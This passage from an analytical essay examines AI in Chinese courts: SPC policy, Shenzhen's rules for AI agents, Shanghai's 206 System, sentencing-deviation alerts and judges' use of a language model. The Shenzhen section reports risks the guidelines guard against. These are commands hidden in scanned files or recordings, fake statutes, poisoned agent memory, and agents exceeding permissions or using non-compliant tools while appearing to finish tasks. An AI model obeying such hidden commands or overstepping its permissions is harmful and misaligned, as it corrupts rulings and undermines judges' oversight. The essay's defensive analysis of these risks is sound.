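The Opinions don't use the type of task to distinguish assisting judges from replacing them. Article 8 supports software that reviews evidence, recommends laws and similar cases, helps with rulings in every category of case, and helps write and check legal documents. Courts therefore had official approval for AI-assisted drafting about eighteen months before Shenzhen completed its system. Article 16 lists large pre-trained language models for judicial use as a research priority, and under article 12 courts are to keep looking for new applications.

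Article 9 covers clerical work such as filing, transcription and searching for a debtor's assets, as well as sorting cases into simple and complex ones. The sorting can influence whether a case gets a quick procedure before one judge or a fuller hearing before a panel. A program that wrongly marks a case as simple may therefore reduce the attention a judge gives that case, even though the program has no direct part in the ruling.

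The stated purpose of article 8 is to make standards of judging more uniform. The SPC thus wants judges to be free to ignore the software, but also wants the software to bring their rulings closer together. These aims are compatible if judges follow good suggestions because they find them persuasive. But a court can also achieve uniformity because judges feel unable to disagree with the software, which would undermine article 5. The Opinions provide no way to tell which has happened.

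### Transparency for whom

Article 6 covers how a system collects and manages judicial data, how it processes legal language, the logic it uses to support a ruling, and how it interacts with people. The "relevant responsible entities" must be able to review, evaluate and register all of this in a form that they can explain, test and verify. The Opinions don't say who these entities are, but the term fits court technology departments and the SPC more easily than it fits a defendant.

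A second sentence in the article is more useful to judges. It requires someone to explain a system's functions, performance and limits in easily understood terms when a court puts it into use. A judge could reasonably cite this sentence to ask for a search tool's error rate. But it doesn't require the judge to mention in the judgment that AI helped with the case, or to show the parties what the AI produced.

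Article 20 provides for the ethics committees but doesn't specify who sits on them, how often they review a system or whether anyone outside the court sees the results. It also doesn't require a court to withdraw a system that fails.

Suppose a judge signs a generated draft without reading it. If the draft relies on a repealed provision, the losing party can appeal because the judgment misapplies the law, and the judge may face consequences under the judicial responsibility system. If the draft is legally sound, the judge has still broken the assistive principle, since nobody decided the case in any ordinary sense, but the losing party has no obvious ground of appeal and probably no way of finding out that the judge didn't read the draft.

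### The March 2026 work report

Zhang Jun repeated the principle in one sentence of his report to the national legislature on 9 March 2026: courts should develop AI-assisted trial systems steadily and cautiously and keep them in an "assistive" position, and only judges can bear judicial responsibility. This wording comes from the text that delegates received, which could be amended in the final version. That text doesn't include the warning about algorithms and fairness that Caixin attributed to Zhang, so the warning may be the reporter's interpretation or something Zhang added when he spoke.

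Just before this sentence, Zhang describes a single national platform that all courts are to use and that extends supervision of the whole process to every case. According to an annex to the report, management is moving from supervision after the event to warnings during a case and prevention beforehand. Zhu and Finder point out that the same part of the report covers Zhang's system of review by court leaders. According to the delegates' text, leaders reviewed 14.163 million cases in 2025, about 39% of the 36.2 million matters that courts concluded, although the two figures may not cover the same things.

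"Only judges" therefore means that software and its makers can't bear judicial responsibility, but it doesn't mean that the judge who heard the case decides alone. Officials could defend this arrangement by arguing that a leader who reviews an AI-assisted draft may catch mistakes in it. The review helps less if the leader checks the draft against the same program's summary of the file, because both the judge and the leader will then miss whatever the program left out.

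Zhang also promised improvements in 2026 to the way courts hold judges accountable. The promise appears in a passage on Party discipline and corruption, and it doesn't mention judges who rely too heavily on AI.

### Shenzhen's guidelines for AI agents

Shenzhen, the city that has gone furthest with language models, has the most detailed rules. Its intermediate court published guidelines on AI on 21 April 2026, according to AsiaNews' *A Shenzhen tribunali più efficienti con l'AI*. The full Chinese text, labelled version 1.0 and dated May 2026, also lists the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data, a Tsinghua University institute and the University of Hong Kong's law faculty as issuers. One of its two drafters, Liu Zhuang, has also published research on how Shenzhen judges use the court's language model.

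The guidelines deal mainly with agents, which are programs that receive a goal, plan the steps themselves and use other software to carry them out. A chatbot might summarise a contract when a judge asks it to, whereas an agent might open the file, find the contract, search for relevant law, draft a passage and save it in the case system. The judge may never look at these additional steps.

The drafters name four groups of risks. The first is the transfer of judicial power, which they warn could leave the judge's role "hollowed out". In their example, a judge orders the system to generate a judgment without first finding facts and reasoning about the law. If judges also hand over the review of evidence, the result is an "automated adjudication chain" that leaves the judicial responsibility system without substance.

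Another risk is that someone may corrupt the agent's instructions. A litigant could hide a command in a scanned document or a recording, and the agent might follow it while reading the file. A party may also submit a fake statute or case invented by an AI system, and the agent may then base its reasoning on it. If the agent keeps a long-term memory, the false information can also affect later cases. AsiaNews describes this group of risks as errors in interpreting rules, which sounds more innocent than the description in the Chinese text.

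The remaining risks concern procedure and control. An agent may use or create a tool that breaks court procedure while appearing to finish the task. It may also act outside its permissions, leak data, or pass an error on to other agents.

*Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, an English summary by the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data, calls the following four bans a "negative list".

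The first ban is on handing over the power to decide. A judge must explicitly make every substantive decision on admitting evidence, finding facts, applying the law and reaching a result. When an AI agent works through several steps, the system must stop at each key decision until a person confirms it. It should also intercept requests for a "judgment suggestion" or one-click conclusion that would replace the judge's decision.

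Shenzhen's ban seems stricter than the SPC's Opinions, which allow AI to help with rulings in every category of case. Under the Opinions, a program's proposal of eleven months in prison is a reference for the judge. In Shenzhen, the same proposal from an agent could count as a forbidden suggestion. The ban could also be read more narrowly, as covering only suggestions that replace the judge's decision. But then it would add little to the assistive principle, because the court would still have to establish whether the judge had really decided.

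Under the second ban, courts may not train an agent on data, or give it data as background for a task, until the data has been cleaned, anonymised and checked for security and legal compliance. As a rule, they must also extract the content of case documents into a structured form instead of giving the agent the raw documents. This makes it harder to hide commands in the documents, but the extraction can also affect the case. If an unusual fact doesn't fit the form, it won't reach the agent, and a judge who relies on the agent may miss it too.

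The third ban is on tools and components that haven't passed security, functional and compliance checks. Users may not install their own. The court's technology and trial management departments share responsibility for approving tools and re-examining them later. This rule is more precise than article 20 of the SPC's Opinions, which doesn't name the department that must act. The last ban is on bypassing technical safeguards such as access limits and activity logs.

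The guidelines are detailed, but by their own description they are a reference. They set no penalties and bind no court outside Shenzhen. AsiaNews notes that without uniform national standards each court has to develop its own solutions, and that other places may lack the staff to copy Shenzhen. The guidelines treat litigants as people whom courts could serve more flexibly and as possible attackers. They don't give litigants a right to know that an agent worked on their case, and they contain far more information for a computer security expert than for a defence lawyer.

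### The September 2026 Opinions cover a different subject

On 7 September 2026 the SPC issued Opinions on AI that are separate from the 2022 ones. They cover how judges should decide disputes about AI, but don't regulate judges' own use of it. According to the SPC's announcement, China still has no dedicated AI law, so the 24 articles explain how existing laws apply to matters such as cloned voices, false statements by chatbots, self-driving cars, personalised pricing and the use of personal information to train models.

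The procedural articles come closest to the subject of AI in court. Mondaq, a legal information site, reproduces much of the text. Under Article 17, parties to AI disputes may ask the court to collect evidence they can't get themselves. If a company controls the relevant electronic data and refuses without good reason to hand it over, the court may accept the other side's claim about what the data would show. Judges may also call on forensic experts and technical investigators to explain how a system works.

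Under Article 18, judges assessing a report based on big-data analysis should examine where the original data came from, how it was cleaned and whether the method was scientifically sound. For a blockchain record, they should ask whether the information was true before it entered the chain. The SPC's summary of the other procedural provisions mentions penalties for using AI to gather evidence improperly or submit false material, and punishment for crimes committed with AI.

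Many of these questions also apply to the courts' own software. A deviation alert is a result of big-data analysis, and a defence lawyer might well ask where the comparison cases came from and which ones the developers removed. But article 18 doesn't give the lawyer a right to ask, because the alert isn't evidence that a party has submitted in a dispute about AI. Under the general principles, judges are to protect people's right to know and to choose when companies or others make automated decisions about them, but this protection doesn't extend to litigants whose judges use AI. The SPC evidently knows what a useful examination of an algorithm involves, so a lack of expertise is a less plausible reason for the silence in the 2022 Opinions.

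### The same words in different courts

Much of this vocabulary also appears in international guidelines, but Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that the agreement is partly illusory. They compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and claim that "reliability", "bias", "transparency" and "fairness" serve different functions in China than in the other three countries.

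One of Lim and Akdemir's examples is China's Uniform Sentencing Assistance System, which recommends a sentence within legal limits to reduce differences between courts. Suppose it recommends twelve months for a thief who is the only carer of a disabled parent, a fact that the program doesn't record. On their account, a common-law court takes reliability to mean accuracy in the individual case, so defence counsel would argue that twelve months is wrong for this defendant. Chinese policy puts more weight on reliability across the whole system. By that standard, the recommendation is reliable if courts in different cities arrive at roughly twelve months for similar thefts, even if it is wrong for this defendant.

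The other words also differ in meaning. To the common-law defence lawyer, bias means that the program treats this client unequally, which violates an individual right. Lim and Akdemir find that Chinese policy presents bias more as a technical defect and a danger to social harmony, which suggests correcting the data centrally. Transparency would let the common-law lawyer see how the program reached twelve months and contest it, while in China it mainly lets supervisors see the process. Fairness depends on the defendant's chance to be heard in the common-law setting, and on how well the authorities govern the whole procedure in China. A court could therefore sincerely report that its program was reliable, unbiased, transparent and fair without giving the defendant anything to challenge.

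Lim and Akdemir argue that judges and litigants have little means or incentive to question the system, and the SPC's Opinions support much of this. Under article 6, unnamed "responsible entities" rather than the parties review the system. But two other provisions fit the argument less well. Individual users have the right to refuse AI, and the duty to explain a system's limits should help a judge who doubts it. Lim and Akdemir also acknowledge that Chinese judges must still apply the law to the particular facts.

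The contrast also seems weaker in practice than in principle. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a sentencing judge to consider a risk score even though the company that made the program kept its method secret. Chinese courts sometimes catch errors case by case. Lim and Akdemir cite a Beijing district court that criticised a litigant's side in 2025 for submitting fake cases, though it imposed no sanction. In the same year, an American appeal court overturned a Georgia divorce ruling because the trial judge had relied on cases that didn't exist. The litigant had a remedy because the mistake was visible in the ruling.

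Another objection is that the comparison mixes politics with procedure. Judges lead the inquiry in France and Germany too, so some of the differences may have little to do with Party leadership. Lim and Akdemir reply that the two can't be fully separated, because court procedure already reflects a view of what the state may do to individuals. That is a reasonable defence of comparing these countries, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to politics and how much to procedure.

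### How much review counts as deciding

Under another rule in Zhang's work report, a drunk driver who switches on driver assistance remains criminally liable. This is sensible, and it works without anyone establishing who was steering. The assistive principle makes the judge answerable in the same way, but it is meant to go further by requiring that the judge actually made the decision.

The Supreme People's Court (SPC) requires judicial personnel to make the ruling but doesn't define what that involves. Shenzhen's guidelines require a judge to confirm key decisions, but don't list those decisions or specify what the judge must read before confirming them. Some vagueness is practical, because an uncontested loan claim needs less reading than a murder trial, and a fixed minimum could become a formality. According to an automatically generated summary on Caixin's website, the Beijing lawyer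 Li Bin wants detailed guidelines on AI in trials and thinks judges should examine the facts personally and not rely on AI summaries alone.

The official rules give no criterion for saying whether a judge who starts from an AI-generated draft and checks it has decided the case. Suppose one judge reads the file, considers the arguments and forms a provisional view, then corrects the draft where it differs. Most people would say that this judge decided the case. A second judge reads the same draft first, finds it plausible, opens two of the cited documents and confirms each step. Both sign, and both are equally responsible if the judgment is wrong.

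## Evidence checks and similar-case alerts in use

Finding out which of those two judges is more common takes observation, and researchers have mostly observed software older than today's language models. Researchers know Shanghai's 206 System best. *Access to technology, access to justice* (Wu and Lin, 2025), the fullest study of it, examines three settings in which prosecutors and judges use the system.

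### A theft case in the 206 System

A task force of judges, prosecutors, police officers and iFlytek engineers built the system, according to Papagianneas. They began with evidence standards, checklists of what a file for a given offence must contain and in what form. China Daily's *Technology in the interest of justice* (2017) reported that the first standards came from an analysis of 591 homicide cases in Shanghai over five years, and that the city's police, prosecutors and courts had not had uniform standards before.

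In a hypothetical case, a warehouse accuses one of its workers, Li, of stealing tools. The police upload security footage, a valuation of the tools and records of two interviews with Li. The program checks the file against the standard for theft and displays a warning, the "red light" in the newspaper report, if the valuation is missing or defective.

It can also compare statements. Global Times' *Shanghai uses artificial intelligence system to streamline justice* quotes an official, Ma, as saying that the system instantly detects contradictions between a suspect's confessions. Suppose Li says in one interview that he took the tools on Monday and in the other that he took them on Wednesday. He may be lying or confused, or an officer may have written down the wrong day. The warning is useful if it leads someone to find out which. But if the police see it first, they can also question Li again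 until his statements agree, and the judge will then receive a more consistent file that is no more reliable.

Prosecutors next decide whether Li should stay in custody until trial. The system has functions for reviewing the conditions for arrest and assessing social harm. In their summary for the University of Cologne, Wu and Lin describe a prosecutor who opens a theft case and within minutes gets similar cases, a suggestion on whether to detain the suspect and a predicted sentence. The sentence recommendation draws on more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven them. Employment history has much less connection with the offence than forgiveness does, and using it could put people in casual work at a disadvantage.

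Li may see the prediction before any judge has considered his case. About 87% of Chinese criminal cases now go through a procedure that offers leniency to defendants who admit guilt. Wu and Lin explain that prosecutors negotiating under this procedure may show a defendant the predicted range and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Li has to decide whether to accept without knowing which cases produced the range or whether the program recorded his circumstances correctly.

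*China uses AI assistive tech on court trial for first time* (Jiang, 2019) describes a hearing at Shanghai No. 2 Intermediate People's Court on 23 January 2019. There were screens in front of everyone present, including the public gallery, and the judge, the prosecutor or the defence lawyer could ask the system to display evidence such as a surveillance video. Sixth Tone's *Shanghai Court Adopts New AI Assistant* adds that several cities had already held test runs, but this court was the first to adopt the software formally.

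Wu and Lin report that defence lawyers have no access to the system, cannot challenge its algorithms and often don't know that prosecutors are using it. The two accounts are compatible if the courtroom screens display documents and recordings but only officials see the sentencing analysis. Liu (2022), in *Judicial Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the system may upset the balance between prosecution, defence and court by strengthening the state agencies, and proposes using AI to strengthen the parties as well.

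The judge can get references during the hearing, and the system can record audio and video of private meetings of the panel and even the adjudication committee. The court's managers could therefore learn the most about how the software was used, while Li's lawyer learns the least.

Some of these details may be out of date. The University of Oxford inventory lists the 206 System as being in its fourth version. Shanghai's courts have also ordered software that will connect them to a platform shared with other agencies, where officials are to handle criminal cases online from start to finish. The order doesn't name the 206 System.

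### Faster cases and fewer rejected recommendations

Wu and Lin combined fieldwork with data from Shanghai's procuratorate, the city's prosecution service. Their summary for the University of Cologne reports that cases handled with AI took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors had prepared with AI and 65.6% of those prepared without it.

Both differences are large enough to matter, but the comparison doesn't establish what caused them. If prosecutors mostly used the system for simple thefts and handled complicated frauds without it, the AI cases would have been quicker even if the software saved no time. Simple cases also tend to leave less room for disagreement about the sentence. The summary omits how prosecutors chose the cases, how many there were, and what period they covered.

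The acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. It may rise because prosecutors' recommendations have improved, or because judges consult the same system and see a similar number. In the second case, the prosecutor and the judge seem to confirm each other, but both rely on the same calculation.

In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin describe an anchoring effect, in which the first number a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it. Prosecutors who saw the system's recommendation first found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. This gives some reason to worry about who decides the sentence, and it bears on that question more directly than any figure on speed. However, the finding concerns prosecutors, and the effect could be weaker on a judge who has heard both sides.

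They also think, as Ji and others had predicted, that the system makes it easier to avoid responsibility, but in their summary they don't report how often anyone has done so. Their finding about defence lawyers is more reliable, because checking who has access to a program doesn't require comparing similar groups of cases.

The researchers found that the software appeared to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentences more consistent, and they don't conclude that courts should abandon it. They attribute many of the risks to the procedures around it, which courts could change, for instance by having judges form an initial opinion before they consult it. Their article also lists problems with the accuracy of the results and with how officials use the system. An installed function may get little use, so a list of the 206 System's functions is a poor guide to how Shanghai courts use it day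 to day.

### How a similar case becomes a warning

A deviation alert depends on which earlier cases the software matches to the current one. Two procurement specifications from Shanghai's courts describe newer search and alert tools in unusual detail. They are reliable evidence of what the courts ordered, but they can't show how judges use the tools.

Under the specification for case-handling software, the program extracts the main features of a case, much as Faxin's search does, and gives each case in the national case database a single similarity score. It leaves out cases that score below 70 and puts higher-scoring ones on a priority list if they resemble the new case in facts, claims and disputed points. The judge can open an earlier judgment next to the details of the current case, with the passages that led to the match highlighted. The cutoff of 70 applies only to the similarity between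 cases, not to how far a sentence may depart from earlier ones.

To produce an alert, the software must also compare outcomes. The same specification calls for 11 models to make criminal penalties more consistent, for example in prison terms for dangerous driving, suspended sentences for intentional injury and fines for fraud. Another 12 check mainly for legal errors and omissions, such as failing to deduct time a defendant has already spent in custody. A reminder about such an error does not limit a judge's legitimate discretion, and it may help ensure the defendant is released on the right day.

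For three offences (dangerous driving, obstructing officials and assaulting police officers), the software is also meant to suggest a sentencing range. It calculates a base sentence, adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating facts and takes account of the range the prosecutors propose. In obstruction and assault cases, it should indicate whether an acquittal is possible, which could help a defendant whom everyone expects the court to convict. It should also warn if the public might react to the case, which adds a political consideration to the legal ones.

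Under the specification for supervision software, due by the end of 2026, the program may deliver an alert silently or force it on the user, depending on the risk. If nobody responds to a low-risk alert for a long time, it can temporarily become a forced one. For one group of alerts about connected cases, the person mainly responsible for the case gets a pop-up, while the presiding judge, the other judges on the panel and the clerk see a static notice. Judges can mark an alert as helpful or unhelpful and record that they have checked and corrected the point.

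The software then compiles these responses by court and by type of alert. Court managers could use the figures to remove alerts that judges find useless, which is one of the stated aims. But they can also see how promptly each court responds, and a court that wants a good response rate has a reason to press judges who ignore their alerts.

Jiajun Luo, summarising his fieldwork for the University of Cologne, describes a stricter arrangement. Judges must search for similar cases before they rule, and court authorities often decide what counts as similar. The alerts compare a draft with earlier rulings and administrative guidelines, and some platforms propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep the original result must justify it to court leaders before continuing. Luo also found experimental drafting software in a Jiangsu court, where judges spoke of "multiple-choice justice".

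Few accounts describe alerts in use, so his carries a lot of weight in the debate. The summary doesn't give the number of courts or judges he studied, or the size of the gap that triggers a warning. It shows that some judges have to answer to their superiors for a deviation, but not that this is the national norm. Whether superiors are involved matters a great deal to judges, because closing a pop-up that only they can see takes a moment, while
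explaining a deviation to the person who appraises their work is harder.

### Li's eight months

Suppose Li's case has reached sentencing. The figures that follow are invented, and nothing suggests that any Chinese court uses these thresholds.

The program finds 200 thefts that it treats as similar. The average sentence is 18 months, with a standard deviation of 4 months. (The standard deviation measures how widely the sentences spread around their average.) The judge drafts a sentence of 8 months. The program subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation:

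(8 − 18) / 4 = −2.5

This puts the draft 2.5 standard deviations below the average. If the court has set the program to warn at anything beyond 2, the judge gets an alert.

But Li returned the tools the next morning, before his employer noticed they were gone. The database records whether a thief returned the property, but not when. Of the 200 thieves, 20 did the same as Li, and their sentences average 9 months with a standard deviation of 2. Li's draft sentence of 8 months is only half a standard deviation below that average, since (8 − 9) / 2 = −0.5, so there is no alert. The other 180 thieves received 19 months on average. Whether the same draft sentence triggers an alert therefore depends on whether the comparison accounts for when the property was returned.

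Matching on more facts would make the cases more alike, but it would also leave fewer of them. The group has already shrunk from 200 cases to 20. If the program also matched Li's age, his record and the value of the tools, it might find only two cases, and a judge can learn very little from the average of two sentences. The software's designers must therefore leave out some facts that matter, and a judge needs to know which ones.

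To keep the 8-month sentence, the judge first has to work out why the alert appeared by opening some of the matched cases, noticing that most of those thieves kept the goods for longer, and finding the evidence of when Li returned the tools. The judge should then give this reason in the judgment, where the prosecutor can dispute it and an appeal court can check it. In a court like those Luo describes, the judge must also persuade a superior.

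The judge could avoid all this by changing the sentence to 10 months. That is exactly 2 standard deviations below the average, so the alert would disappear. Li would then spend two extra months in prison, and his sentence would be longer than average for people who did what he did. It would also enter the database and slightly raise the average for the next person who returns stolen goods early.

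The alert would have been useful if the judge had mistyped 18 as 8 or had taken a bribe. The calculation would have been the same in either situation as it was here, so an alert can be a good reason to review a sentence without being a good reason to change it.

### Supervision built into the platform

Papagianneas's work on the Jiangxi and Yibin platforms, which screen for sensitive cases, shows how such warnings fit into the court hierarchy. He explains in his thesis that the Jiangxi platform sends such a case to a court leader, who must choose a supervisory measure on the platform. The platform also checks for procedural errors at 41 points in the process. Higher courts may use the resulting data to evaluate both judges and court leaders.

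The Yibin platform makes inaction harder. It records when a leader fails to respond to a warning or decides not to supervise. If a judge misses a deadline, the platform can freeze the case until the judge reports to a leader, who reviews the matter and unfreezes it. Certain sensitive cases also go to a higher court, which may supervise them itself. Papagianneas calls the result a "digital iron cage" because judges and leaders can act only through a limited set of recorded options.

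Both platforms screen for sensitive cases, and Li's theft probably isn't one. But leaders may supervise four types of cases, including those where the ruling may conflict with an earlier decision of the same or a higher court. A deviation alert could be an early sign of such a conflict and so give a leader a recognised reason to ask about Li's 8-month sentence.

Judges may sometimes want supervision. In Yibin, they can ask their superiors to supervise a case, and leaders can refuse if they think a judge is avoiding responsibility. Papagianneas observes that supervision brings a second person into the decision and so spreads the responsibility for it. This may appeal to a judge who is answerable for life.

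The official justification for supervision is that it protects the public from corrupt or unfair judges. Papagianneas explains that Chinese legal ideology treats it as a last line of defence for social fairness, and that courts were long vulnerable to local political and business interests, which led to many corruption scandals. A judge who takes bribes for light sentences risks exposure if colleagues can see that the sentences are light.

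The new procedures limit the supervisors too. Yibin's rules forbid oral instructions from leaders as a hidden form of the old system of approving judgments. A leader who disagrees with a sentence can't replace it alone and has to refer the case to a meeting of professional judges or to the adjudication committee. Earlier research found that leaders avoided recording their interventions, even legitimate ones. If the platform makes leaders record them, a judge under improper pressure has some evidence of it.

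This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because a leader can still telephone the judge without the platform recording it. Superiors have also exerted improper influence themselves. Papagianneas notes that under Hu Jintao, China's leader until 2012, officials often pressed courts to change decisions to appease the public, although reforms under Xi Jinping have reduced this. Neither platform's report offers evidence that bribery or arbitrary rulings declined after the court introduced the platform.

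The Jiangxi report is more convincing about the platform's problems, which officials had no obvious reason to invent. When a higher court overturns a ruling, the platform notifies the original judge, who may object in writing, and a review committee considers serious disagreements that remain. But lower-court judges were reluctant to object, and some higher-court judges resented those who did. Some local courts made little use of the platform. These problems suggest that rank still mattered more than the new right to object, and that the platform only partly constrained judges.

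### What researchers can and cannot see

Papagianneas planned to observe judges at work at several sites to find out how automated tools affect decisions, but the COVID-19 pandemic closed China to him soon after he began. He tried to continue by message and telephone, but his contacts gradually stopped replying. In 2022, people with personal connections to judges passed on a short questionnaire for him. One judge answered, treating the reform as a technical solution to technical problems and avoiding or deflecting questions about fairness. Other judges told his contacts that their superiors had refused permission because he worked at Leiden University.

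Researchers inside China also have difficulties. Senior Chinese academics told him that even their presence in courts had become a problem, despite decades-old personal relationships with judges.

Papagianneas relied on documents. These can show which steps a platform records and which choices it offers, but not how judges respond. Officials wrote the reports on Jiangxi and Yibin for other officials, which he thinks makes the descriptions more reliable. But the judiciary selected both platforms as models for other courts, so the reports probably leave out failures.

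Interviews can reveal why a judge changed a sentence or what a judge fears will happen after ignoring an alert. They work less well when the judge needs a superior's permission to speak, especially if the questions are about that superior. Few judges would readily tell a stranger that they sign drafts without reading them. An observer at the court could see who receives an alert and how long the judge spends on it, but a judge may take more care when someone is watching.

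Access also influences what researchers find. Wu and Lin had data from the prosecution service, so their study is especially informative about prosecutors. A researcher with equally good access to defence lawyers might have learned more about plea negotiations in which the prosecutor could see a prediction that the lawyer didn't know about.

Researchers could answer some of the remaining questions using the courts' own logs. If they had the draft from before each alert and the final judgment, they could count how often judges changed a sentence, in which direction and by how much. They could then read the full files to see whether the program had overlooked something like Li's early return of the tools. The feedback that Shanghai has ordered from its suppliers would provide part of this information, since judges can record that they checked a point and corrected it. But it wouldn't show whether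 a judge made a change because they found the alert persuasive or because they wanted to avoid a conversation with the court president.

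## How Shenzhen judges work with a language model

Researchers know more about Shenzhen's system than about most Chinese court software, mainly because Liu Zhuang, an associate professor of law at the University of Hong Kong, was able to interview about twenty of its judges and developers. He did so between July and November 2024, in the first months after the launch, and has stayed in touch with them. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes how the judges worked and examines one danger of it in an experiment. Liu discussed later developments in a long press interview, 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The official account comes mostly from a white paper of 23 September 2026, which Southern Metropolis Daily's *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026) summarises.

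Liu is less independent of the court than an outside auditor would be. He co-wrote the court's guidelines on AI agents and is deputy director of a Ministry of Justice laboratory for legal big data. He thinks wider use of AI in the courts carries little risk and brings large benefits. But he also wants the courts to put every judgment online, and his HKU Faculty of Law page, *Prof. John Zhuang Liu*, lists a 2022 article about missing judgments, "Authoritarian Transparency". His favourable view of the system should be treated with some caution, but his reports of its faults are more persuasive because his ties to the court give him no reason to exaggerate them.

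### What the court built

Shenzhen's intermediate court started the project in 2023. It had too many cases, ChatGPT had just shown what language models could do, and the SPC's 2022 Opinions encouraged courts to experiment. The court worked with a Chinese AI company, which Liu doesn't name. He describes the court as more of a technical partner than a customer. It supplied money and eleven judges, who worked on the project full-time in a role much like that of product managers at a technology firm. A module for screening new claims went into trial use in January 2024. On 28 June the court opened the main system for civil and commercial cases throughout the city, and later added administrative and criminal cases.

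The developers fine-tuned an existing Chinese language model, training it further on all current statutes, administrative regulations and judicial interpretations; judgments from the public website and the SPC's case database; legal books and articles; and answers from the SPC's question-and-answer service for judges. At launch, the training data came to about two trillion Chinese characters, and the model was roughly the size of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. By 2026, according to the white paper, the developers had made three major changes to the architecture of the underlying models and more than 500 smaller updates. The judges Liu interviewed in 2024 were therefore using an earlier and probably much weaker version.

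Courts posted 19.2 million judgments on the public website in 2020 but about 5 million in 2023, before recovering to nearly 11 million in 2025. Unless the court added unpublished judgments, the first model had relatively few recent ones to learn from.

The system also uses retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on an official legal database. Liu thinks this has made the risk of invented content extremely low. He points out that Chinese judgments are based on statutes rather than earlier cases, so the program mostly has to find the right article of a law, which is easier than finding the right precedent. Many judges told him that the model hardly ever invented an article. Their testimony is useful, but it isn't an error rate. Judges can easily notice an article that doesn't exist, but they may not notice when a draft leaves out an article that should have decided the case.

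To decide where AI could help, the developers divided court work into five stages and 85 steps. For each step, they asked what information people had to check repeatedly, which documents people had to sort by hand, and which of these tasks software could take over. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) had earlier listed four stages: filing, document review, hearings and drafting. Zheng also gives the figure of 85. This figure shows how widely the software reaches but indicates little about its influence on rulings, because checking a claim form and drafting the reasons for a judgment each count as one step.

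In 2026 the court added agents. One kind helps the judge with a particular type of dispute by extracting the relevant facts, doing legal calculations and offering analysis. Another handles routine procedure. It follows a case through its stages, reminds the judge what is due and, once the judge confirms, prepares procedural documents or archives a closed case. A judge can also ask an agent a question, and the agent plans the tasks itself and answers from the case file. SRIBD, the research institute that worked on the guidelines with the court, describes the present architecture as "multi-agent secure collaboration".

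### From the case file to the draft

When a civil case arrives, the system extracts the parties, dates, amounts and evidence from the electronic file and builds an index. It then summarises the facts from the complaint, the defence and the exhibits, and identifies the points in dispute. According to the white paper, work on the file that could once take a whole day now sometimes takes well under an hour, and the judge then checks and corrects the result.

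Judges in Chinese civil hearings commonly use the list of disputed points to tell the parties what to argue about. If the list omits a point, the parties may spend the hearing on the other points.

Before the hearing, the system suggests questions for the judge to ask, based on the type of claim, the facts and the disputed points. The court thinks this helps less experienced judges learn how a hearing runs. That is plausible, but these judges are the least likely to notice when the system omits the best question. During the hearing, according to China Daily, the software can analyse statements as people make them and point out inconsistencies.

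Liu considers helping with the reasoning in judgments to be the core function. Once the judge has reached a preliminary decision, the model writes the passage explaining why the facts and the law lead to it. The software follows the SPC's document templates and proofreads the text. China Daily reports that preparing a document now takes less than five minutes, down from an hour.

According to the white paper, by the end of August 2026 the system had helped judges read files in 609,000 cases, run 269,000 hearings and write 678,000 documents. The document count may include routine orders as well as judgments, so it doesn't show how many people have received a judgment whose reasons a model drafted.

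### Three steps

Liu and Li found that judges and the model shared the writing of a judgment in a regular way:

1. The judge reaches an initial decision.
2. The model writes reasons for that decision.
3. The judge revises the reasons and completes the judgment.

A Shenzhen judge who follows the three steps decides who should win before reading the model's draft reasons. In Shanghai, by contrast, Wu and Lin observed that prosecutors found it hard to depart from the 206 System's recommended sentence when they saw it first.

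The interviews show that early users said they worked this way, but not how common it was among the city's judges, of whom China Daily counted 1,173. Some of the twenty or so interviewees were developers, and all were talking about a prestigious project that their court had just launched. An interviewer also can't see whether a judge had made up their mind before asking for a draft or had only entered the result that seemed likely.

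The court describes the same pattern as Liu's interviewees. According to its white paper, the drafting function works from findings of fact, a choice of law and a result that the judge has already settled. This agreement makes the pattern more credible, but the two accounts aren't fully independent, because the court designed the software and some of the interviewees built it.

A more important limitation is that the three steps begin late in the case. Before the judge reaches an initial decision, the same system may have summarised the file, listed the disputed points and suggested questions for the hearing. The steps describe the drafting of a judgment well, but the software may already have influenced the judge's initial decision.

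### Will judges go on deciding first?

Liu and Li expect the pattern to remain stable however far AI advances. Liu said in the interview that it would not change for at least ten years. He argued that AI cannot yet judge facts and will not be able to for a long time, and that even if it could decide whole cases, it would remain an assistant because Chinese law makes the judge responsible for the ruling.

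The technical ground is the weaker of the two. It is a long-range forecast about software that has already changed a great deal since 2024, and in Shenzhen the line between finding facts and reasoning about them isn't sharp. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, told Xinhua that in one case the system flagged discrepancies in loan agreements, and she looked further and resolved a long-standing dispute in a single hearing. The software influenced which facts she looked for, which seems to have helped in this case, but it didn't find them itself.

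An advantage of the argument from responsibility is that it doesn't depend on the state of the technology. But it establishes only who is responsible for the judgment, not the order in which that person reads, decides and writes. A judge who read a model's proposed result first and then signed it would be just as responsible.

Responsibility could still preserve the pattern indirectly, if judges who are answerable for life insist on making up their own minds. But if a future model were right more often than a busy judge's first impression, responsibility could also undermine the pattern, because a judge afraid of being overturned would have a good reason to look at the model's answer before deciding.

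For now, the software's design probably does more than the responsibility rule to ensure that judges decide before the model drafts, because the drafting function requires the judge to enter a result. A requirement built into software is harder to neglect than a habit, but the court could remove it in an update. A judge can also satisfy it without much thought, by entering a tentative result to see whether the draft looks convincing, and the record will still show that the decision came first.

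第一财经 reports that some people inside the courts also worry that software which drafts judgments or gives guidance on the result may go beyond assistance and in substance affect judges' independent decisions. Liu answers that producing reasons isn't the same as producing a ruling. That is true, but the losing party reads the reasons, an appeal court examines them, and writing them can change the ruling.

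### The echo of bias

When judges write their own reasons, they sometimes find that they can't justify the result they had in mind. The evidence doesn't support the next step in the reasoning, or the article of law they planned to apply requires something that nobody proved. They then have to reconsider the case, and may change the result.

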